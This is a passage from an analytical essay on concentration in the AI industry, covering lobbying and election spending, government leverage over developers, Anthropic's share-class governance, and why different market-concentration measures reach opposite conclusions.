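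These shares of lobbying spending cover only eight companies that a journalist chose, and a different list would change them. More than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). If the others together spent as much as the eight, with each spending only a little, the HHI would fall to about 400. The HHI also depends on how much of the spending concerned AI. If only half of the spending by Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft did, the HHI would be about 1,370, and Oracle and Anthropic would replace Google and Microsoft in the top four.

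Published totals for the same company also differ. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, gives $5.3 million for Alphabet's second quarter, while the table has $3.57 million for Google. For the whole of 2025, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) gives Alphabet $13.1 million, while Raw Story cites $16.6 million from Issue One. The totals probably differ because they include different subsidiaries and outside firms. Using Issue One's higher figures for Alphabet and Microsoft changes Alphabet's rank but barely changes the index, which is then about 1,640.

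The third-quarter totals have a similar problem. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) adds up the companies' own filings and gets $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the lobbying statute's. The different definitions make Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the others, but they can't change the sum of the same three filings. POGO probably counted something extra, such as fees that outside lobbying firms reported.

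Issue One also counts lobbyists. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 in the second quarter, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. Thirty-one of the 324 worked for at least two of the six companies, so even a count of lobbyists can't be divided cleanly among them.

Companies enter their lobbying costs in the EU's Transparency Register once a year, usually as a range. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, added up these entries in October 2025. They found that the digital industry spent €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta spent €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each. The ten largest spenders accounted for €49 million, or about a third. Meta spent $26.3 million on lobbying in the United States in 2025, more than any other company.

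### Why spending is a poor guide to influence

Lobbying costs these companies little relative to their revenue. Anthropic spent $2.11 million on it in the third quarter, about 12 cents for every $1,000 of revenue. When a company could easily spend a hundred times as much, its share of lobbying spending is a poor measure of how hard it could lobby.

Spending may also rise because a company is in trouble. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, thinks Anthropic learned in June how much one agency's decision could cost it and is now spending accordingly. That is plausible, but the dates fit poorly. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose by 26 percent in the second quarter, although the export controls on its models applied only in the last weeks of that quarter. In the third quarter, when the effect should have been fully visible, its spending rose by 7 percent and OpenAI's by 28 percent.

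Companies also lobby for different things. According to Hoefer, Anthropic concentrates on export controls and safety standards, and OpenAI on copyright, energy and infrastructure. Infobae lists OpenAI's contacts with officials about legal protection for competitors that share information with one another, a subject on which the leading developers presumably agree. Adding their lobbying budgets together makes sense for that subject, but much less for safety rules.

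### Election spending

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects data on spending in American elections. Most of this spending that isn't by candidates or parties goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They must name their donors and report what they spend on each race. Affiliated non-profits can run advertisements about issues without naming donors, so the FEC's records show only the minimum spent on political influence.

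Two networks focused on AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First's campaign arm. That share alone puts the HHI of the campaign arm's donors at 2,500 or more. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, so a table of corporate donors would leave it out.

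The size of Leading the Future depends on when the money is counted. Of the figures below, the first and fourth come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), the second and third from HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), and the last from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

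| Leading the Future's money | $ million |
|---|---|
| Commitments it announced | 140 |
| Raised by the whole network in late 2025, by its own account | 125 |
| Raised directly by its main committee, from the FEC filing | 50.3 |
| Spent on the midterms | at least 54 |
| Spent on primaries | 27.4 |

Public First, which supports stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, outspending Leading the Future. This contradicts a claim by the head of an AI safety campaign group, quoted by POGO, that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Both networks spent much less than some other donors. Elon Musk, who controls the developer SpaceXAI through SpaceX, spent more than $445 million, though not specifically on AI, and the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million.

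### What the money bought

Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 (85 percent) had won when NDTV Profit made its count, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59 percent) had won. These rates are weak evidence of the money's effect on the results, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

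The race that both networks fought hardest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, lost it in June, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. One race can't show whether the attack advertisements made the difference, whether the $15 million helped at all, or whether Bores would have lost without spending from either network.

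The win may also have hurt its backers. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. HR NEWS, citing an analysis of FEC records by the Intercept, reports that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries and then largely stopped. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

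Candidates backed by heavy spending lost several of the autumn's biggest contests. Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races there. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. These results don't prove that the spending had no effect, since the candidates might have lost by more without it. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

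Winning candidates do not always do what their donors want. Leading the Future's committee spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and Donalds then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

Democrats took control of the House, and Senator Ed Markey predicted a flood of subpoenas to technology executives. The incoming members include Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California and had Public First's support. But a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that any AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group trying to block laws needs to persuade far fewer people than one trying to pass them, so equal spending by the two sides does not necessarily mean equal influence.

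### Access

Access means the chance to make a case to decision-makers. The European Commission publishes the meetings that commissioners, their close advisers and senior officials hold with lobbyists, so researchers can count meetings by company. No comparable record covers the whole US government, and analysts there rely mostly on appointments and press reports.

Issue One counts several such cases in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, received a seat on the White House's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, Oracle's Larry Ellison and Marc Andreessen also had roles in the administration's policymaking. The White House then intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing planned for July. The intervention is better evidence of influence than the seats, because it was a government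 action and not just an opportunity to speak. But Issue One can't show that lobbying or donations caused it, since the administration may have had its own reasons to protect the companies.

Movement of staff between companies and government raises the same doubt. Christopher Liddell, who served in the Trump White House, now sits on Anthropic's board. David Sacks moved from venture capital to the White House, where he ran AI policy and argued for a light federal framework. When an administration appoints someone who already agrees with the industry, its policy matches what the companies want, although their lobbyists may have changed nothing.

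### Dependence on a supplier

A government that can't do its work without one company's model has a reason to treat that company leniently. The best measure of this dependence would be how much work would stop if the supplier left and how long it would take to replace, but public contract records don't include either. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Measured by maximum contract value, the four companies have equal shares and the HHI is 2,500. But if only one of their models were cleared for a particular classified network, the department would depend entirely on that developer there.

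The records also name the seller, who may not be the developer. An agency that uses Claude through a cloud company can appear as the cloud company's customer. Counting contracts therefore tends to understate how much a government relies on the few developers behind many sellers.

Future suppliers also lobby. Dozens of defence companies that specialise in AI spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026).

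### Outcomes, and what would have happened anyway

Whether bills pass, fail or change is the most direct evidence of political influence, but the same outcome can be interpreted in opposite ways. The industry failed to persuade Congress to bar states from regulating AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, still called it a good quarter for the companies because very little else had changed. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, adds that Kak attributes the mildness of American regulation to the lobbying. Two years earlier, lobbyists and lawmakers similarly told reporters for ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that the absence of AI legislation showed the industry's lobbying campaign had worked.

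The problem with this argument is that Congress passes few bills on any subject. Lawmakers have introduced at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress. Suppose each had a 5 percent chance of becoming law without lobbying and a 1 percent chance with it. About five would pass without lobbying and about one with it. Lobbyists could then claim credit for about 98 failed bills when they had stopped only about four. In Dahl's terms, their power over each bill is the 4-percentage-point change in its chance of passing, so a count of failed bills greatly overstates their power.

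A count of defeats can understate influence in the same way. The cryptocurrency industry outspent every other industry in the midterms, yet the bill it wanted most failed to advance in the Senate by 49 votes to 50, according to Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*. A list of outcomes would show only a loss, though the industry may have won over several of the 49 senators who voted yes.

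Researchers sometimes infer influence from the order of events instead. In December 2025, one of Leading the Future's committees spent $118,350 on advertisements against Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI bill, the RAISE Act. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* notes that reports soon followed that the governor might weaken the bill. The advertisements may have worked, or the governor may already have had doubts and the campaign may have spent its money when the decision was due. A convincing test would compare New York with similar states where nobody ran such advertisements, but few states have come close to passing a law of this kind.

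Comparing drafts of a bill can be more informative. Issue One reports that Meta tried to insert a clause into the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. If a company's wording appears in the final law, that is good evidence that legislators took it from the company, though they might have written something similar themselves.

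Interviews with insiders provide further evidence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which policy comes to serve an industry at the public's expense. The experts mainly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and 13 named advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten named influence over academic research, nine the management of information, seven the industry's social status and seven its influence on the media.

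The study is useful mainly for identifying the channels of influence. It counts how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works, and its sample of 17 people is small. Still, the channel experts mentioned most, Bachrach and Baratz's second face of power, is the one that spending data cover worst.

Companies can also fill the agenda with milder proposals. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Sarah Myers West argued in 2024 that firms had set a tone of self-regulation and created their own standards forums, which then became central to the industry's governance. An agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026 fits that description. OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, and Trump called the pact "morally binding". Truthout sees it as proof that Silicon Valley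 now holds power, since the government got no means of enforcement. But the government also got six companies to accept audits without passing a law. Deciding who influenced whom would require knowing what each side would have done without the deal.

### What governments can do to the companies

Governments have several ways to make AI companies act, and they used most of them in 2026.

| Lever | Example | Effect on the company |
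|---|---|---|
| Export controls | June order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Restricted access until the government lifted the order |
| Procurement | Defence department's supply-chain sanctions on Anthropic | Threatened its government business; a court ruled against the department in August |
| Subpoenas | Federal Trade Commission's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI | Required information on safety incidents and privacy |
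| Informal requests | White House request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 | No legal duty to comply |

Kommersant's *в 2026 году ИИ-компании вложили рекордные суммы в лоббирование в США* (2026) reported the June order, the request to OpenAI, and talk in Washington of the government taking stakes in leading developers.

Dahl's measure is easier to apply in this direction. Anthropic would almost certainly have kept selling its newest models if the government had not intervened, but the order forced it to restrict them. The government therefore raised the probability of restriction from near zero to near one. No figure for lobbying or donations shows an effect of nearly that size on a government.

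The government's power has limits, because a company can go to court. askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that on 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Scoring the sanctions on the day Hegseth announced them would therefore have overstated the government's power.

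Much of this policy never becomes a general rule. Gregory Allen, a former adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that even written policy often amounts to a letter to one company. A count of AI laws therefore misses much of what the government does. It also misses much of what companies lobby about, since a firm facing a decision about its own model has more to gain from one meeting with the right official than from campaigning on a bill.

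### Who controls the company

The measures so far treat each company as a single unit, so they don't show who inside it decides what to build, whom to supply and which campaigns to fund. Voting rights are a separate measure of concentration. Anthropic's are unusually well documented because the company published them in October 2026, before its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

Ownership and control are far apart. The seven co-founders own about 10 percent of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A separate company of theirs, Founder LLC, holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters and no right to profits. Everyone who holds ordinary Class A shares, including the founders, splits the other 49.9 percent. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal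 holding at 1.6 percent of all votes, so if the seven vote the same way they have

$$50.1 + 7 \times 1.6 = 61.3\%$$

of the total.

An HHI of vote shares would badly understate the founders' control. Their special share contributes about 2,510 points, roughly the score for a company with four equal holders, but its 50.1 percent of the votes decides every simple-majority question. A voting-power index accounts for this. The version that the lawyer John Banzhaf made famous counts how often each voter can turn a defeat into a win, across all possible combinations of voters. Only Founder LLC can ever do so, and it always can, so it has all the power on these questions and the equivalent HHI is 10,000.

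Inside Founder LLC, power is spread evenly. Each founder has one vote, and any four of the seven decide how to cast the special share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. One founder's vote is decisive only when the other six split three against three. If each of them voted at random, that would happen in

$$\binom{6}{3} \Big/ 2^6 = \frac{20}{64} \approx 31\%$$

of votes. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president, are brother and sister. If they always voted together, they would decide 62.5 percent of the time. Real founders don't vote at random, and these seven have worked together for years, so disagreements may be rare. Even so, the arrangement differs from that of SpaceX, where The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* says the recent share listing concentrated power in Musk alone.

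The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds a single Class T share that elects and removes four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' voting majority decides the other three seats. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but directors it has chosen could. The voting-power index therefore gives the founders all the power over ordinary shareholder proposals, the trust all the power over who forms the board's majority, and public shareholders no power over either.

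If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the special share without payment and the founders' control ends, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports, which would slow an outside buyer trying to replace them.

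The share classes also determine which modified HHI fits Google's stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. The low figure, which is for a stake without control, is therefore appropriate, even though Google's stake was worth more than $100 billion when the shares were first sold. Google and Amazon get whatever influence they have over Anthropic mainly by selling it computing power and distributing its models.

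## Why do analysts of the same period reach opposite conclusions?

At the end of 2025, AI was close to a monopoly by some measures and widely dispersed by others. The values below are for that date or the nearest one with data.

| Measure | Value | Direction since 2023 | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by maker | HHI 4,570–4,870 | No clear change | Near-monopoly |
| AI chips, by owner | HHI 1,270–1,360 | Up since 2024 | Moderately concentrated |
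| Running AI chips, by user | HHI 325–1,000 | Probably up | Dispersed so far |
| Makers with a model on OpenRouter | 85 | Up from 43 in January 2025 | Easy entry |
| OpenRouter tokens, by maker (April 2026) | HHI 1,117 | Down 26% since January 2024 | Competitive |
| OpenRouter spending, by maker (April 2026) | HHI 3,436 | Up 72% since January 2024 | Highly concentrated |
| Business spending on models (survey) | HHI 2,770–2,914 | Down by up to a quarter, or slightly up | Highly concentrated |
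| Model market, by an unstated proxy (early 2026) | HHI 2,086 | Down 54% | Opening up |
| Visits to chatbot websites (October 2025) | HHI about 5,400 | Probably down | One dominant product |
| Time a model keeps the top general score | About three months | Down from a year | Contested lead |
| Organisations lobbying on AI in Washington (first half of 2025) | More than 500 | Nearly doubled | Many voices, a few big spenders |

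Concentration is often high but falling, or lower but rising. Visits to chatbots were very concentrated but becoming less so, while ownership of chips was much less concentrated but becoming more so. Analysts who publish an overall verdict usually rely on only a few measures.

### Whom the analyst counts

Two assessments of the companies that build models seem to contradict each other. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, said in June 2025 that "the bench of key players in this market hasn't changed much" in two years. Seven months later, *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026), a paper for the European policy think tank cep, said that models had become "notably more competitive than we anticipated".

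Brennan and colleagues asked whether the same companies were still present, and listed Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. They noted that Microsoft backs OpenAI and that Amazon and Google back Anthropic. They used no concentration index because they were studying control over computing power, data, skilled staff and routes to customers. Myers West had already called AI "a creation of concentrated industry power" in 2024, partly because the same few firms had steered academic research for over a decade, an influence that market shares don't measure.

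Küsters and Kullas treated each developer as a separate company and looked at leaderboards, shares of the market for coding tools and worldwide downloads of open-weight models. Their comparison runs from March 2024, when versions of GPT-4 dominated the best-known leaderboard, to late 2025.

Both accounts can be accurate. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, which Demirer and colleagues count as evidence of a dynamic market, but all three are also on AI Now's list. The lead can change every few months without any newcomer reaching the top.

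DeepSeek fits AI Now's account less well. Küsters and Kullas treat its R1 model, released in January 2025, as perhaps the most disruptive development of the period, but Brennan and colleagues leave the company out. The omission is reasonable if concentration is measured by revenue, because DeepSeek charged so little, but it is harder to defend now if the measure is use, since Chinese developers had about half of OpenRouter's tokens by autumn 2026.

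Grouping developers with their backers can also change an index a great deal. Counting Anthropic as part of Google in the 2025 survey of business spending would raise the HHI from 2,770 to at least 4,450. Google has only a minority stake without votes, so combining the two overstates their connection, but treating them as unconnected leaves out the money and computing power that Google supplies.

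### Which part of the industry, and when

The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reaches opposite conclusions about different parts of the AI supply chain. It describes leadership in models as "highly contested" but the risks in the wider supply chain as "real, persistent and expected to intensify".

The evidence on models consists of counts. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The OECD also tracks an "AI Economic Frontier", made up of the cheapest model at each level of quality. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and models usually stay there for only a few months. Yet the OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic and says that data on market shares are hard to get.

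The evidence on inputs is older and consists of shares. The brief puts the three largest cloud providers at 74 percent of the cloud market and Nvidia at 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, both for 2023. Küsters and Kullas put the same three cloud companies at 63 percent in mid-2025. The drop suggests that the cloud market quickly became less concentrated, but the two sources probably define the market differently. Ownership of AI chips became more concentrated over much of the same period.

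Frost and colleagues also describe the largest AI companies as "engaged in fierce competition" while reporting that these companies' share of the economy is growing. Both can be true because a group's share can rise while its members compete harder with each other, and a race to build data centres would probably cause both. The share they measure is that of a group of up to 20 companies among all listed non-financial firms in a country. In the United States, the group accounted for 21 percent of capital spending and 11 percent of revenue in 2024. Their data on deals are more relevant to concentration within AI. The American giants took part in nearly 70 percent of recent investment deals involving model companies, which supports AI Now's focus on backers.

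Analysts sometimes disagree about data from the same marketplace and year. Demirer and colleagues stress that no model dominated every use on OpenRouter in 2025. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to train their own model, uses OpenRouter's 2025 token data to stress that a few commercial providers dominate tasks such as translation and programming, and advises governments that they are unlikely to compete effectively in those fields. The two analyses differ only in whether they treat the market as all uses together or each task separately. However, the guide's advice relies too heavily on the concentration index. Translation was the most concentrated task but also among the cheapest, so its low price is a better reason for a government not to build its own translation model.

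*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (Barnett, 2024) argues that people talk past each other because they mean different things by concentration. Barnett separates the development of models, the provision of services built on them, and control over what the systems do. In October 2024, Barnett thought development was clearly concentrating and provision was probably consolidating, but control looked "more diffuse" because many users decide what to ask of the models. Barnett gives no index or market shares, and cares about the distinction mainly because it bears on whether AI systems could ever act together towards a single goal.

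Later evidence complicates the middle category, because provision spread to more companies while the hardware behind it became more concentrated. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, while the hyperscalers' share of AI chips also grew. Barnett also overstates the control that users of closed models have, since they can choose the task but can't stop the developer from changing or withdrawing the model.

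### Levels, trends and starting dates

An analyst's conclusion can depend on the starting date. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, the concentration index for the model market fell by 54 percent between early 2023 and early 2026, but by only 9 percent between early 2025 and early 2026. A series that starts in 2023 is likely to show concentration falling because GPT-4 was far ahead of all other models around then.

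Analysts can also disagree because their data end on different dates. OpenRouter's data on tokens by maker show concentration falling if the series stops in April 2026, but hardly any change if it runs to late November.

Analysts sometimes have little choice about when to start a series. Epoch AI starts its series on the hyperscalers' share of computing power in 2024 because its records of Google's chips begin only in 2023, and totals based on less than a year of data were unstable. The series shows a rise, but it can't show whether ownership was more or less concentrated before the boom.

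The number of developers that meet a fixed standard is almost certain to rise over time. *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking about one of its working papers, reports that 14 companies had surpassed the original GPT-4 by October 2024. By contrast, only four developers were within five points of the leader on Epoch AI's general index in May 2026.

Conclusions also depend on the threshold for "highly concentrated." *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency holdings, reports its results against both the 2010 and the 2023 US merger guidelines, and two of its figures change category depending on which guidelines are used. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, two of the five figures, those for 2025 and 2026, also change category.

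### What better data would settle

Some disagreements would end if companies published more, or if analysts checked what their figures cover. Estimates of Nvidia's share of AI chips include 65 percent by computing power, 90 percent in the OECD's brief and up to 92 percent in Küsters and Kullas's paper. Most of the gap probably comes from Google's own chips. But the 92 percent figure appears to come from a report on graphics cards for personal computers, a separate market.

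Epoch AI's ranges for the computing power of OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 overlap too much to tell which had more. Google could settle this by disclosing how it divides its chips. It could also fill the largest gap in any index of model sales by publishing separate revenue figures for its models. An independent survey asking businesses how much they spend with each developer would provide a check on the figures that investors publish.

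The dispute over the price of the best models comes from different definitions. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds no clear downward trend in flagship prices, while the OECD finds sharp declines in every segment. The first study defines a flagship as any model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A model leaves the category when its price falls below $5, which limits how far the category's prices can fall. The OECD adjusts prices for quality, which is the better way to measure what a given level of ability costs.

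Other disagreements would remain even with perfect figures, because analysts expect different consequences from the same shares. Similarly, Fogelson and colleagues warn that when capability leads are measured, a finding that developers are converging may be "imposed by the choice of performance metric". More test results wouldn't help until people agreed on which abilities matter.

### Can newcomers restrain the leaders?

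In the theory of contestable markets, even a lone seller must keep its price near cost, because a rival could enter, undercut it and leave without losing money. The OECD uses a looser version of this idea when it argues that the critical question is whether AI markets will stay open to challengers, however concentrated they are today.

The best evidence for this view is the fall in prices. According to INET's article, some observers thought in late 2024 that the leading developers were barely covering their variable costs. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* uses a statistical test to date the start of the faster decline to May 2024. That month DeepSeek offered a model for $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI released GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's price.

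That test is weaker than its reported p-value of 0.005 implies. Du tried many dates and kept the one with the largest break, which gave a test statistic of 5.74. The p-value would be right if the date had been chosen in advance. After a search, the usual cutoff for significance at the 5 percent level is about 5.9, so the result just misses it.

Falling prices don't prove competition either. Du attributes nearly all of the fall in costs to better software and model design, and even a monopolist usually passes on part of a cost saving.

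Newcomers could also restrain leaders by making it easy for customers to switch. Many businesses now use routing, in which software sends each request to the most suitable model. Costa cites a method that cut costs by 85 percent on one benchmark and 45 percent on another. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion. Frontier developers now offer their own model pickers, but one limited to a single company's models saves customers money without giving rivals any business.

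The opposing case starts with the fact that nearly all the newcomers on OpenRouter in 2025 released open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet handled less than 30 percent of the tokens that year. Küsters and Kullas cite an estimate by Nagle and Yue that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by choosing open-weight models. If a 90 percent discount doesn't persuade most customers to switch, the threat of entry can't tightly limit what leaders charge.

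That argument assumes the cheaper models were really as good. Open-weight models do worse on tests with private data, so some customers who paid more probably got more for it. Customers have also since shifted a much larger share of their tokens than of their spending to cheaper models.

The evidence fits a limited version of the theory of contestable markets, which assumes that a company can enter a market and leave it without losing money. Newcomers hold down the price of abilities they have matched, which usually takes them a few months. They do much less to limit the price of the newest ability, because a company can't recover the cost of training a frontier model that fails to sell. The leaders' finances suggest the same thing. Anthropic's margin on sales through cloud companies seems to have roughly doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026, so the price war of late 2024 no longer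 describes its business well.

### Do bottlenecks in chips lead to fewer model makers?

INET's article makes the strongest case that concentration in AI inputs will eventually lead to concentration among model developers. The computing power used in frontier models has grown 4.1-fold a year for 15 years, so the fixed cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising, while serving one more customer costs relatively little. Data and skilled researchers are also scarce. A developer with more users collects more data to improve its models, and one with better AI may build the next generation faster.

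Frost and colleagues cite a pattern that the economists Beraja and Buera describe in other innovative industries. Companies first compete intensely to win the market, then many leave and the industry ends up concentrated. The OECD points to search engines and social media as markets where competition eroded this way.

In March 2024, Küsters and Kullas called AI models a "winner-takes-most" market because of high training costs and scarce expertise. By January 2026, they thought the problem with chips was as serious as before, but they were much less concerned about models. Two years of tight chip supply had not reduced the number of serious competitors.

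China is another counterexample. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and that share had been falling. Yet their models handled about half of OpenRouter's tokens a year later. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because other companies can host open-weight models on their own chips, and distillation has probably saved Chinese developers some computing power. But it does show that a country can have a small share of chips and a large share of use.

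Küsters and Kullas still worry about bottlenecks. They discuss an objection drawn from the economist Friedrich Hayek's work, that intervening early may do harm because competition uncovers information regulators cannot have in advance. They respond that "surface-level dynamism might mask deepening structural bottlenecks". Several well-funded developers have been able to rent chips and hire researchers, but the next generation of models may need data centres that use a gigawatt of power, which few companies can afford.

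This argument combines two mechanisms that would have different effects. If suppliers are squeezing out rivals, they should start refusing them chips or charging them more. So far, Google and Amazon have sold enormous amounts of computing power to Anthropic, although both make competing models. If rising costs are the problem, weaker developers would stop trying to compete even if no supplier refused them. SpaceX could be an early case, since it rented its first large data centre to Anthropic and its own developer, SpaceXAI, gave up the use of those chips. However, SpaceX is also expanding its second site.

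The life-cycle theory is hard to test because it predicts fierce competition now and concentration at some unstated later date, so today's competition doesn't count against it. Closed developers leaving the frontier would support it, as would a widening gap between the leaders and everyone else. Several more years of new closed developers reaching the frontier would be good evidence against it.

### Does an open-weight model from a large company count as diffusion?

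Other companies can host and adapt an open-weight model, but an index can reflect this only if it assigns market share to the hosts. DeepSeek's models handled 38 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of November 2026. If ten companies had each hosted a tenth of that usage, it would add about 1,440 points to the HHI when credited to DeepSeek, but only about 144 when credited to the hosts.

Analysts who see open weights as diffusion can also point out that the leading makers keep changing. Tunguz describes DeepSeek losing its early lead to MiniMax and Moonshot, before models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent changed the order again. A customer unhappy with one maker's next release has several others to choose from.

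The sceptics' strongest point is that although anyone can run today's weights, only a company with a great deal of money and computing power can train a successor, and it may decide not to release it. Alibaba and Tencent are among the 20 AI giants in Frost and colleagues' bulletin, so their growing share of open-weight use hardly moves power away from large companies. According to research cited by Küsters and Kullas, a few groups that compress and repackage models for ordinary hardware have also become gatekeepers for everyone who relies on their versions. The OECD adds that open models can draw developers into one company's tools and so strengthen its position.

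Both sides are right about different things. Open weights let more people use the abilities that models already have, and protect those users from losing access. They do little to spread the capacity to create new abilities, which remains with the few companies that can pay for training. A hospital that wants a dependable model for its records gets most of what it needs from open weights, but a government that wants a say in what the next generation of models can do gets very little.

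## Which measure fits which question?

Concentration in AI raises different worries, and a measure that suits one can mislead about another. The table lists four common worries and the measures most directly relevant to each.

| Worry | Measures to use | Figure that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| High prices | Revenue shares among models that customers could switch between | Token shares, or concentration in a cheap input |
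| Loss of access | Dependence on a supplier and the cost and time of replacing it | The supplier's share of the whole market, or its number of business ties |
| Capture of policy | Spending, access to officials and outcomes, read together | Lobbying totals alone |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Capability lead, control of compute and control inside firms | Revenue or usage shares |

### High prices

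For questions about overcharging, revenue shares are the place to start, because a firm that overcharges collects the extra money. Token shares can be misleading. Chinese models handled about half of OpenRouter's tokens in autumn 2026, but according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The revenue shares also have to come from a market in which customers could switch between sellers, so an index for customers who need the newest closed models should leave out the makers of open-weight models.

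High concentration in a cheap input such as gallium hardly affects prices. Akimitsu derives this from a standard result about costs, in which $C$ is the cost of making one unit of a product, $p_i$ the price of input $i$, and $\theta_i$ that input's share of the cost:

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \theta_i$$

If an input accounts for 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling the input's price makes the chip about 0.1 percent more expensive. Nvidia's share of AI chips matters far more, because hardware is the largest part of the full cost of running a model.

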